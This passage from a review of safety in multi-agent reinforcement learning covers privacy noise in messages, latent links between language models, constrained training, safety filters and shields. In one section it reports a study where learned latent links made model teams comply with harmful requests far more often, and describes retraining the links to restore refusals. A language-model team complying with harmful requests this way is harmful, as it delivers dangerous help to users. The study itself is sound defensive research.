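With a budget of 0.1, the error is as large as the whole range of possible totals. In the coin-flip signalling game, where the receiver needs the secret itself, a budget of 1 would limit the pair to 73% success whatever code they learned. Senders can compensate for noise only when the task depends on something other than the secret, or on an average over many secrets.

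DPMAC, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose for longer tasks, adds random privacy noise with variance σ² to each number in a message. The sender draws its messages from a learned distribution, and because it trains with the noise in place, it can reduce that distribution's variance to compensate. If the best total variance is 5 and the privacy noise contributes 3, the sender can learn a variance of 2. If the noise contributes 8, the message is too noisy even when the sender reduces its own variance to 0. The sender also cannot offset the noise by using larger numbers, because the method caps the size of messages.

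The required noise rises steeply as the budget ε shrinks. In the paper's formula, the noise variance σ² is proportional to α/ε, and α grows roughly as 1/ε when ε is small. Making a small budget ten times smaller therefore requires about 100 times the variance.

Zhao and colleagues tested three simulated tasks involving navigation and hunting, with five runs each. At budgets of 1 and 0.1, two older communication methods with added noise did worse than agents that sent no messages, so the noisy messages were misleading. DPMAC usually lost only a little performance and did at least as well as the silent agents. At a budget of 0.01, DPMAC still worked well on two tasks but did clearly worse on predator–prey.

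Its results at 1 and 0.1 were very close, despite the large difference in noise. The senders may have adapted well, or the teams may have needed little from their messages.

The strength of the protection is also uncertain. The experiments add enough noise to protect a single step, but protecting an episode of T steps requires T times the variance. The formula also requires each agent to base its message on a random sample of its past steps and send it to a random sample of teammates, which reduces the noise needed. But in the published procedure, agents use their current observation and action and send the message to everyone. Scores may therefore be lower under the full guarantee than in these experiments.

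### Repairing links between language models

Language models in a team usually exchange text, but they can also send their internal states through a learned link, a small network that converts one model's states into input for another. People cannot read these messages, so rules about wording do not apply to them. A designer can instead train the link based on what the receiving model does with them.

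Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a need for restrictions on messages even when nobody had tampered with the latent links between models. They trained the links only on harmless tasks and left the language models unchanged, yet the linked teams complied with harmful requests much more often than teams that exchanged text. In the two-model team, the probability that the receiving model began its reply with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link.

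The researchers then repaired links that had been deliberately compromised. They alternated between harmful requests and harmless questions with known answers, and updated only the links. The rewards were

harmful request: (−N − J + S) × g

harmless question: (3A + S) × g

J is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how fully the reply complied with the harmful request. N is 0 if the reply began with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise. A is the score for the answer to a harmless question. S is the share of letters that belong to the Latin alphabet, which discourages gibberish, and g reduces the size of the reward for very short replies. When g does not reduce the reward, a clear refusal in English earns 1, full compliance earns −1, and a correct answer to a harmless question earns 4. The reward for harmless questions matters because a link that made the receiver refuse everything would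 score perfectly on harmful requests.

Harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three kinds of team and three kinds of damage. The table compares repaired links with the original links and with text. The results for repaired links are averaged over the three kinds of damage. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions on which guessing earns about 25%.

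| Team | Communication | Harmful compliance | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Text | 4.4 | 51.5% | 33.7% |
| | Original links | 31.1 | 65.3% | 35.7% |
| | Repaired links | 5.6 | 60.0% | 27.9% |
| Chain of three | Text | 3.2 | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| | Original links | 31.7 | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| | Repaired links | 6.3 | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Two experts and a summariser | Text | 12.5 | 80.6% | 34.7% |
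| | Original links | 20.8 | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| | Repaired links | 2.4 | 78.5% | 43.0% |

Averaged across all teams, repaired links scored about the same as the original ones in mathematics (67.4% against 67.2%) and slightly lower in science (33.6% against 36.4%). But the two-model team scored below its original level on both tests after every repair, and its science score was close to chance. In the team with two experts, the repair removed nearly all of the tendency to comply and left accuracy about the same, so the team largely did not need that tendency for the tests.

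This is more direct evidence than the studies of drift or noise, because the penalty was for unsafe behaviour and the researchers measured both safety and usefulness. But the repair included extra practice on harmless questions, which may have hidden some of the loss of usefulness it caused. A control group of links given the same practice but no safety reward would show how much. Neither accuracy test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking which household chemicals not to mix, so a repaired team could refuse many of these without its scores changing.

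## Safety limits during training and the loss of joint exploration

Safety limits change agents' actions, unlike message penalties and content rules, which change what agents tell each other. Teams tend to have the most accidents during training, when they also need to try joint actions that do not work yet. The evidence is more direct than in the message experiments because most researchers penalised unsafe events, such as collisions or speeding, and measured both safety and return.

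### How a limit becomes a price

In symbols, with J_R for the expected return of a policy π and J_C for its expected safety cost, a safety constraint poses this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Most methods replace it with a single quantity, the Lagrangian, in which the price λ is the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

The agents adjust π to raise L, and a separate rule adjusts λ, which cannot be negative, to lower it. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* why this leads back to the original problem. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ drives L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays below the limit, L is lowest when λ is 0, which leaves only the return. The policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to minimise L is therefore the one with the highest return among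 those that meet the limit.

In practice, training alternates between the two adjustments:

1. The agents run some episodes, and the algorithm records the average safety cost C.
2. The algorithm estimates how much more return (A_R) and how much more cost (A_C) each action led to than expected.
3. Each agent makes an action more likely if A_R − λA_C is positive and less likely if it is negative.
4. The price changes to λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets the size of the step.

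With a limit of 25 and η at 0.01, a team with a cost of 85 raises the penalty weight by 0.6 in one round. If the team then cuts its cost to 5, the weight falls by only 0.2 per round. Costs cannot go below zero, so the weight never falls by more than η times the limit per round, although it can rise much faster. With a limit of zero, it never falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the policy breaks the limit if the weight reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly.

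Gu and colleagues introduced two methods that later studies use as baselines. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a safety penalty to MAPPO, a common training method for teams. MACPO updates the agents one after another, each by a small step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. In theory, every MACPO update keeps the team safe and never lowers its return. With neural networks the calculations are approximate, and *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that they do not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

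Penalties also work less well for teams than for single agents. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a single learner with a flexible enough policy loses nothing by solving the penalty version of the problem. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that this need not hold for agents that choose their actions separately. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 10 if both enter a work area and nothing otherwise. The safety cost is 10 whenever one or both enter, and its average must not exceed 5. A central controller can flip a coin and send both robots in half the time, which meets the limit and earns an average reward of 5. If each robot flips its own coin, each can enter at most 29% of the time. Both are then inside together 9% of the time, and their average reward is 0.86. If a message let them share one coin flip, they could earn 5 again. Without the limit, both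 robots would always enter and the message would not help, so a safety limit can make communication more valuable.

### When the price outruns the learners

Suppose two robots can carry a large shelf together for a reward of 10, or small boxes separately for a reward of 1. As beginners, they deliver the shelf one time in five and average 0.5 collisions per attempt. With practice, they would always deliver it and average 0.1 collisions. The safety limit is 0.2 collisions per attempt, which the skilled pair would meet.

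With a penalty of λ, an attempt is worth 2 − 0.5λ to the beginners and 10 − 0.1λ to the skilled pair. The beginners do better with small boxes once the penalty passes 2, while the skilled pair would keep carrying shelves until it reached 90. If the penalty starts at 0 and η is 0.1, it rises by 0.03 per attempt, so the beginners have about 67 attempts to improve.

If the robots switch to small boxes, their collisions stop and the penalty per collision returns to zero within about 100 rounds. They may still not return to the shelf, because relative overgeneralization, as in the penalty game, can keep them from coordinating even after the penalty is gone.

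Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments show how much the weight on the safety cost matters. In one StarCraft battle, eight agents each controlled one soldier against eight enemies. The safety cost was the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of survivors if any enemy was still alive at the end, and the limit was zero. The researchers scaled reward and cost so that they counted equally at a weight of 1. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

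| Price | Safety cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned slowly, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Fast controller, reaching 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

No version met the safety limit, but a moderate penalty weight made the team both safer and more successful, probably because soldiers who stay alive can keep fighting. At the two highest weights, the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out, which gave them the worst possible safety score because every survivor counted against them. They may have done this because they discounted the future, so a penalty at the end of a long battle mattered less than losing soldiers now.

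An early penalty did no harm in itself. On the two-legged robot from their test of messages, the researchers set a limit of 5 on speeding and started the penalty weight at 1 instead of almost 0. The return was 2,266, compared with 1,974 for the usual start, and the speeding score was 4.0 compared with 18.2, though the three runs of each version varied widely. Under a looser limit of 25, making the penalty weight react ten times faster cut the return from 2,527 to 1,149 and the speeding score from 16.6 to 0. The agents lost more than half their return for safety that the limit did not require.

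Agents can also have few safety violations early in training because they cannot yet do the task. After a million steps on the same robot, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO had almost no speeding, but their returns were 791 and 207 because they had not yet learned to move properly. Their lack of speeding at that stage is weak evidence of how they would behave once they could run.

Limits do not always lower returns. In Gu and colleagues' tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian achieved higher returns than unconstrained MAPPO on tasks with a four-legged robot. But no method achieved a higher return on any task than HAPPO, which also has no limit. The effect of a limit also depends on the algorithm. *OmniPiano* (2026) used single-agent methods to control four robotic hands at a piano, with a limit on motor power. The two stricter limits lowered accuracy under CPO, but under CUP accuracy was lowest with the loosest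 limit.

### Rewarding new observations

Exploring under a safety limit is hard partly because the usual way to encourage exploration is to reward random actions. Near a partner or a wall, random actions cause collisions, which raise the safety penalty. Aydeniz and colleagues instead gave agents a bonus for varied observations, which an agent can earn by moving steadily into unfamiliar territory, without acting erratically. In simple environments, the bonus for an observation was 1 divided by the number of times the agent had seen it in the episode, so a third visit earned 1/3. In more complex ones, it was log(D + 1), where D is the distance to one of the nearest earlier observations. They called the method E2C and added it to MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

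They ran each method ten times in six domains:

- **Rovers.** Teams of six to ten rovers had to observe points of interest, and an observation counted only if three or four rovers made it together. E2C earned about as much as unconstrained MAPPO with half the collisions.
- **Physical deception.** Three agents tried to reach a landmark before an opponent. All constrained methods ended with similar returns, but E2C with a team limit reached its best level in about half as many steps as the versions without the bonus.
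- **Keep away and predator–prey.** The constrained agents without the bonus learned to stand still to avoid collisions and failed the task. E2C agents earned high returns at low cost.
- **Two robots with divided joints.** E2C had higher returns and lower costs on both the four-legged and the two-legged robot.

The agents that stood still are the clearest example of a safety limit preventing joint behaviour. They met the limit by abandoning the task, although the E2C agents showed that it could be done safely.

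In a stricter rover test, with six rovers and a safety limit of 2, agents rewarded for random actions did worst. They could not meet the limit, so the penalty on them kept rising. Constrained agents with no exploration bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but were much worse at the task.

These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from reversing the limit's effect on exploration, because the researchers did not give the novelty bonus to agents without a limit. Those agents might have improved just as much, which would mean that the bonus helps agents learn these tasks with or without a limit. If they improved less, the difference would measure how much exploration the limit had suppressed.

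### One limit for the team or one for each agent

When each agent has its own safety limit, it can also have its own penalty weight. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this weight changes after every episode according to the agent's safety record. Aydeniz and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single limit and penalty weight for the whole team. For a fair comparison, they set each agent's limit to an equal share of the team's limit.

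A team limit lets agents take different roles. Suppose six rovers have a joint limit of 20 collisions, or about 3.3 each if it is split evenly. One rover works at a crowded spot and has eight collisions, while the other five have two each. The total of 18 is within the team limit. With individual limits, the busy rover would exceed its share, and its penalty per collision would rise until it left the spot, even if no other rover could do the work more safely.

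In the rover experiments, team limits gave better returns than individual limits as the number of rovers grew, including in the hardest version, which had ten rovers and required four for each observation. In keep away and predator–prey, the two kinds of limit performed about equally. Individual limits are easier to compute for large teams because each agent estimates its costs from its own observations, whereas a team limit requires an estimate based on everyone's observations and actions.

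A team limit can be unfair to careful agents, who face a higher penalty when a teammate has an accident. Deciding how to divide the blame is a separate design problem. A team limit can also hide risk, because one rover could cause all 20 collisions without breaking it. This matters if the same people work beside that rover every day.

Aydeniz and colleagues also give a formula for the highest cost a team can have after an update. It adds the predicted effect of one agent's new policy to the old cost, plus a correction for how much all the policies changed. They adapted it from Gu and colleagues' formula for individual costs, but it does not always hold for shared costs. Suppose two robots collide if both enter a junction, and each enters 10% of the time, so the chance of a collision is 1%. If both switch to entering 90% of the time, the chance rises to 81%. The formula gives a maximum of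 only 9%, because it includes the predicted effect of just one robot's change and the correction is zero when a task has a single step and no discounted future. The experiments used a practical approximation and do not depend on this formula, but agents that each check only their own change could together break a team limit.

### Warnings on a shared blackboard

In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) tried to reduce the conflict between exploration and safety by letting agents warn each other. At each step, an agent uses its own observation to estimate the probability of a safety cost in the next few steps. If the estimate passes a threshold, the agent posts it in a message on a shared blackboard, along with a summary of its position, an intent signal and a yield signal. Each agent then reads up to three messages from teammates in similar situations and chooses its action. The threshold adjusts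 so that agents post about 5% of the time.

Each message also carries a penalty of 0.001. This penalty should not cause the silence trap, because the agents learn to predict danger from recorded safety costs and can start posting before other agents understand the messages. But training does not assign meanings to the intent and yield signals, and the researchers did not test what the signals came to mean.

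Each method ran with three random seeds for three million steps. The next table shows averages over four velocity tasks, in which agents jointly controlled a robot with a speed limit. The permitted safety cost was 25 per episode. Feasible return comes from the best checkpoint within this limit, and early return covers the first million steps.

| Method | Feasible return | Early return | Peak cost | Final cost |
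|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 1,221 | 231 | 12.3 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 881 | 2 | 1.5 |
| MACPO | 738 | 622 | 79 | 6.9 |
| HAPPO, no limit | 1,023 | 1,124 | 792 | 536 |
| MAPPO, no limit | 866 | 1,023 | 855 | 525 |

Co2PO's feasible return was 6.5% to 7.9% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's on every velocity task. Part of this gain may come from moving at speeds closer to the limit. Both teams were within the permitted cost at the end of training, but Co2PO used about half of it and MAPPO-Lagrangian only 6%, so they were not equally safe.

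The methods also had different settings. The penalty weight started at 0.1 in Co2PO and 0.78 in MAPPO-Lagrangian, and the learning rate of Co2PO's agents was more than five times as high. These differences, rather than the messages, could explain much of Co2PO's early return and early speeding. To find out what each part of Co2PO contributed, Patel and Truong removed parts and trained again with the other settings unchanged. This table gives the feasible returns on two of the robots.

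| Version | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Messages at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training in predicting danger | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the blackboard, Co2PO performed almost exactly as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian. The low initial penalty weight and fast learning therefore did not raise the feasible return by themselves. The messages probably account for the gain, although with only three seeds it could be due to chance. On the four-legged robot, constant messages were no better than no messages and may have been worse. Agents that had not learned to predict danger ended with a safety cost of 28.2 on that robot, above the limit.

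Position and yield signals seem better suited to agents that move around each other than to the legs of one robot. Patel and Truong tested this in three MultiGoal tasks, where separate agents navigated a shared space. They write that no method met the limit in any of these tasks, yet they report a feasible return of 10.0 for Co2PO and 7.1 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Their full results explain the discrepancy. In the easiest task, every method had zero safety cost, so the limit made no difference, and HAPPO scored highest with 13.0. In the other two, every method exceeded the limit in every evaluation episode. In one of these, HAPPO had the highest return (8.8, against 2.6 for Co2PO) and the lowest cost (47, against 79). The MultiGoal tasks therefore provide no evidence that the warnings helped agents keep to a limit while sharing a space.

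The Co2PO and E2C experiments did not measure coordination directly. Both studies report return and safety cost, but not how often agents attempted joint actions, whether they changed course after a message, or how well they worked with unfamiliar partners. The rover task comes closest, because the team earns no reward for a point of interest unless several rovers arrive together. Patel and Truong's test without the blackboard shows that messages were useful under a limit, but they did not repeat the test without the limit, so the results do not show whether the limit changed how useful messages were.

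### Violations during training

Several methods protect exploration by tolerating violations early in training. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a single agent a looser limit at first and tightens it later. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) adjusts the limit to the agent's current performance, because an untrained agent held to the final limit may never earn a reward to learn from. Two untrained agents carrying a shelf together could benefit in the same way, but neither study tested a team.

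Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of its three million training steps to comply with the safety limit, compared with 16,000 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Between 29% and 45% of its evaluation episodes on the velocity tasks broke the limit, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Patel and Truong accept that Co2PO's violations may be unacceptable in some real systems, but their description of the violations as brief and confined to early training seems inconsistent with their own results. The peaks listed for the separate tasks range from 126 to 154, at least five times the limit, but the average peak is given as 231, so the size of the worst violations is unclear.

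Training in a simulator makes such violations harmless if the simulator predicts costs accurately. Shmueli and Shperberg's agents learned mostly in a simulator built from real experience. The simulator underestimated costs in 17 of the 18 runs that the researchers checked, and in two of the settings it did so by about a third. The agents also needed real episodes to improve the simulator. With a cost limit of 25, their average cost in those episodes reached 83 on one four-legged robot before falling back below the limit.

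The evidence that teams need early violations is also weak. E2C agents explored better while keeping their safety costs low, and in physical deception the version with a team limit met that limit sooner than the other methods. In Co2PO, a low starting penalty weight improved the final result only when combined with the blackboard. Patel and Truong did not test the blackboard with MAPPO-Lagrangian's higher starting weight. That combination might have produced the extra return with far fewer violations.

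## Safety filters that override agents' actions

A designer who cannot accept safety violations during training can use a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before the agents carry them out. Most studies of filters measure safety directly by counting collisions or interventions. They also show that filters can harm coordination in two ways. Robots can block each other permanently even when none of them acts unsafely, and partners can no longer tell from an agent's movements what it meant to do. In some games, however, a filter has helped agents cooperate.

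### The nearest safe action

Many robot filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe situations, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) consider robots whose centres are a distance D apart and must stay at least S apart. They set h = D² − S², and the filter permits an action only if

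dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. When the robots are far apart, h is large and the filter lets it fall quickly. The filter allows only a slow fall as h approaches zero and no fall at zero, so robots that start safe stay safe. The filter picks the permitted action u closest to the policy's proposal û, the one with the smallest |u − û|². If the proposal is permitted, the robot carries it out unchanged.

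The condition depends on how both robots move. Grover and colleagues divide it equally, so that each robot can run its own filter without knowing the other's plan. For two robots driving straight at each other, each one's speed can then be at most

γ (D² − S²) / (4D)

### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots enter opposite ends of a corridor that is too narrow for them to pass each other. Each robot's policy selects a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The required separation is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second.

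| Distance between robots | Highest permitted speed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.94 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The filters start to slow the robots when they are 2.4 metres apart, and the robots creep towards a standstill about 1 metre apart. Each filter is correct, because driving forward would be unsafe and stopping is the safe option closest to the proposed speed of 0.5 metres per second. One robot would have to reverse to let the other through, but neither filter will ever select reversing. The robots would have a perfect safety record, and an engineer who tested either one alone would find no fault.

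Grover and colleagues call this state deadlock. They proved that two robots always deadlock if they start on the line between their goals and each has to get past the other. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because both still move only along that line. In open space, deadlock requires exact alignment. Two robots can deadlock in only a vanishingly small share of their possible positions, and two wheeled robots stalled only when they faced each other perfectly. Corridor walls force robots into that alignment, so deadlock is normal there.

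Larger groups can also deadlock without walls. In a real experiment, three robots deadlocked when they started at the corners of an equilateral triangle and had to cross to the opposite side. There is one possible deadlocked arrangement for two robots, but there are four for three robots and 18 for four robots.

### Getting robots moving again

Grover and colleagues point out that nudging stalled robots at random can be unsafe, and that the same filter then takes over again and may bring them back to a standstill. Their method starts once the robots have almost stopped far from their goals, and rotates them around each other at exactly the safe distance until they have swapped places. They proved that two robots then reach their goals without stalling again. But the rotation needs open space, so it would not work in the narrow corridor, where the robots have to decide which of them reverses.

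Where corridors cross, robots only need to settle who goes first. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a central controller that chooses both robots' accelerations, u₁ and u₂, and adds this term to the cost it minimises:

−b (q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

Here b is the maximum braking, and the designer sets the two q values. If q₁₂ is the larger of the two, the cost falls as robot 1 accelerates more, so robot 2 yields. Rostomyan and colleagues proved that deadlock cannot occur if one robot has priority over all the others and every stopped robot's own controller wants to move forward. In simulations with two robots, swapping the q values reversed the crossing order. When the robot with priority broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other crossed first, because the preference does not fix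 the order. The robots in this model cannot reverse, so priority alone would not get two robots past each other if they met head-on.

Other designs set priorities or require progress without a central controller. In *LiveNet* (2024), each robot checks whether its projected path crosses another's, and if so, the slower robot yields. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) refines a rough plan in steps, starting with loose safety limits and tightening them before the plan is final. It also adds barriers that require progress towards waypoints along a corridor.

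### Freezing in a crowd

A robot moving among people can stall even when it is the only one with a safety filter. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classes every forward path as unsafe once the crowd is complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Better forecasts of each person's path do not prevent freezing, which Trautman and Krause concluded has little to do with either the predictions of individuals or their uncertainty. Suppose people walk towards a robot with gaps of 0.6 metres between them, and the robot needs 0.8 metres. Even with a perfect forecast of their present paths, the robot would find no way through, although two people would each step aside by 10 centimetres if it kept coming. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a later paper, argues that a robot can avoid freezing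 if it anticipates this cooperation, and develops a model of how people and robots make room for each other. The safety of such a robot depends partly on people stepping aside.

### What partners can infer from a filtered action

A filter also changes what teammates can learn from an agent's actions. Suppose a robot at a junction is equally likely to intend to go or to wait, and its partner sees only whether it moves. Without a filter, the robot's movement carries 1 bit of information about its intention. If a filter blocks half of its attempts to go, the movement carries only 0.31 bits, because a stationary robot may be waiting or blocked. A partner that assumes every stop is intentional will conclude that the robot wants to wait 75% of the time, rather than 50%, and may plan badly when the filter is inactive.

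If the robot signals whenever the filter blocks it, the partner recovers the full bit, because a stationary robot that sends no signal is waiting and one that signals tried to move. The recovery is complete only because the robot can move in just one direction. If it could choose among several, the signal would reveal that it had tried to move but not where.

The filter also makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its proposals are unsafe. A robot may stop and receive the same reward whether it proposed stopping or driving into its partner. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found that a standard learning method can therefore overrate unsafe proposals. Agents trained with this method and a filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

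Gadipudi and colleagues propose an alternative that uses a central filter only during training. The policy learns only from actions that the robots carried out. It also learns to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions, where a controller that adds sideways movement to prevent deadlock proposes the actions. Robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, and between 93% and 100% of them reached their goals. In the most crowded scenes, at most 11% of such robots reached their goals under an earlier method that rewards agents for staying safe with the filter in place. A robot without a filter carries out the actions its policy selects, so partners can again infer its intentions from its movements. Gadipudi and colleagues did not test whether this improves coordination.

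### Telling neighbours that a filter has acted

In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging*, Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave agents a signal of this kind. A team of simulated drones had to position themselves to relay messages between two moving targets. Before a drone moved, its filter checked whether the move could cause a collision with any drone in radio range. If so, the drone stayed where it was. Each pair of connected drones also saw a flag showing whether the filter had just acted between them. The researchers knew that drones could immobilise each other, but they left the drones to learn to avoid deadlock instead of adding a rule to resolve it.

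The table shows averages over 100 test episodes. Coverage measures how well the drones kept the targets connected. The filter was on in every test, so all teams had the same protection from collisions.

| Training | Coverage | Filter interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no flag | 37.6% | 27.0 |
| Filter and flag | 50.1% | 20.5 |
| Filter, flag and a penalty of 10 per blocked move | 45.0% | 15.3 |
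| As above, but the first blocked move ends the episode | 10.9% | 9.8 |

Training with the filter and the flag improved coverage and reduced interventions. But the first team trained with neither, so it first encountered the filter in the tests. No team trained with the filter alone, so the table does not show how much the flag contributed.

In a second, more informative comparison, Galliera and colleagues trained another team in which the flag showed only that a drone had been blocked, not which neighbour was involved. This team earned less reward and triggered the filter more often, particularly late in training, so knowing which pair was in conflict seems to help. The drones also saw each other's last action, which may have revealed the direction a blocked drone had tried to take.

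The last two rows cover designs that also penalise agents for triggering the filter. The penalty of 10, which was small next to the reward of 100 for connecting the targets, cut interventions by a quarter but also reduced coverage somewhat. Ending the episode did far more harm, probably because it also gave the drones less practice in recovering from a block. Galliera and colleagues suggest that drones may even use the filter to do their task better. A drone could, for example, rely on it as a brake and work closer to its neighbours. If so, fewer interventions do not always mean better coordination.

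*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) combined a filter with a reward for varied messages. Two simulated flying robots and one ground robot searched a 10-metre square for three targets, and each sent messages of 16 numbers to robots within 4.5 metres. The filter scaled down a proposed action, to zero if necessary, until the robot avoided every place that a neighbour could reach in the next 0.1 seconds. At the top speed of 10 metres per second, this reserved 1 metre for the neighbour's movement, on top of 1.05 metres for the two robots' bodies and a margin. The filter was therefore meant to keep robots about 2 metres apart, although they would touch only at 1 metre. Allowing for the worst that a neighbour might do leaves less room for working together.

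The message reward for each robot was

0.1 × Σ [ 1 − cos²(c, c′) ]

where c is the robot's message and the sum runs over the messages c′ of the other two. It is highest when the messages point in unrelated directions. The team with this reward had the highest total score in training, but the score included the reward itself. A robot could collect up to 0.2 per step, or 20 points in 100 steps, compared with 10 for reaching a target. It could do so by always sending the same message, as long as its partners sent different ones, so the reward does not require messages to carry any information.

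In 200 test runs, teams with and without the message reward typically found one or two targets, but the reward led the robots to share the work more evenly. Since every version of the team used the filter, the study does not show how the filter affected communication.

### Central and local filters

A central filter checks all the agents' proposed actions together, while a local filter checks only one agent's. Local filters can fail to prevent collisions even when each one does its own check correctly. Suppose the barrier condition leaves two vehicles a joint allowance of 1, and each plans to use 0.8. Each filter counts only its own vehicle's use and approves it, but together the vehicles exceed the allowance by 0.6. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) describes a simulation in which two vehicles collided in this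 way after both had accelerated.

Giving each vehicle half the allowance works only if both can act to avoid a collision. In another simulation, two vehicles drove past a stationary third, which could not do its half, and collisions followed. In 100 random trials with five vehicles and an obstacle, Jankovic and Santillo also found that vehicles whose filters considered only their own actions took longer to reach their destinations than those under a central controller. One local controller matched the central one. It predicts every vehicle's actions, then corrects for the difference between its prediction and what the others actually do, so it can account for a partner's filter without a flag.

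Central filters take more computing time as teams grow. A team of 20 robots has 190 pairs to keep apart, and Gadipudi and colleagues measured a central filter at 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. Their filter-free policy needed 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

For tasks with a limited set of situations and actions, designers can work out in advance which actions a filter, or shield, permits. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) compared a central shield with factored shields, each guarding a 3 × 3 block of a grid. The factored shields prevented all collisions, and agents learned about as well with them as with a central shield or with none. The researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents. But according to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), factored shields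 can leave agents stuck at the border between two blocks, because neither shield has information about the other side and so both reject some safe moves. The paper instead merges the shields of agents that come close to each other.

Local shields have a more basic limitation when agents must act together. Suppose two robots can safely lift a crate together or both leave it alone, but the crate falls if only one lifts. A central shield can permit both safe combinations, but local shields cannot, because if each robot may either lift or wait, one may lift alone. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a method that searches for a set of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination is safe. In the crate example, the only such sets either require both robots to lift or require both to wait.

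*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one common way to build a filter is to start from a joint action known to be safe and add actions for each agent as long as every combination stays safe. If it starts from "both wait", it can never add lifting, so the robots can't do the task. The paper proposes contracts between agents that designers certify in advance, and the agents learn which contract to choose. For the crate, one contract could require both robots to lift and another could require both to wait.

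### Shields that steer agents towards cooperation

If the local shields for the crate permit only lifting, the robots coordinate from the first step. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields that steer agents towards one outcome of a game in this way. Their shields change the probability of each action:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

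Here π(a) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to action a, P(safe | a) is the probability that the action is safe, and P(safe) is the average of P(safe | a) weighted by π(a). Suppose an agent cooperates 10% of the time, and the designer rates cooperating as 100% safe and defecting as 20% safe. P(safe) is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the shield raises cooperation to 36%. If the designer rates defecting as 0% safe, the agent always cooperates. "Safe" means only that the agent follows a rule the designer has written, even if breaking the rule would hurt no one.

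The clearest example is the stag hunt, in which two players each earn 5 if both hunt a stag and 2 if both hunt hares, while a player who hunts the stag alone incurs a penalty. Both outcomes are equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares and earned 1.99 per round, showing the same relative overgeneralization that kept hunters from their prey in earlier experiments. A shield that ruled out hares left hunting the stag as the only action, so both players earned 5.00. A second shield steered players towards a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag 60% of the time. In evaluation, they hunted it 58% of the time and earned 2.63, close to the expected 2.6.

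In a grid version, the agents still had to find the stags and arrive together. A weak shield required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while a strong one promoted it everywhere. The table shows averages per episode over five runs.

| Shield | Stags caught together | Lone attempts | Plants harvested | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 68.5 |
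| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 386.9 |

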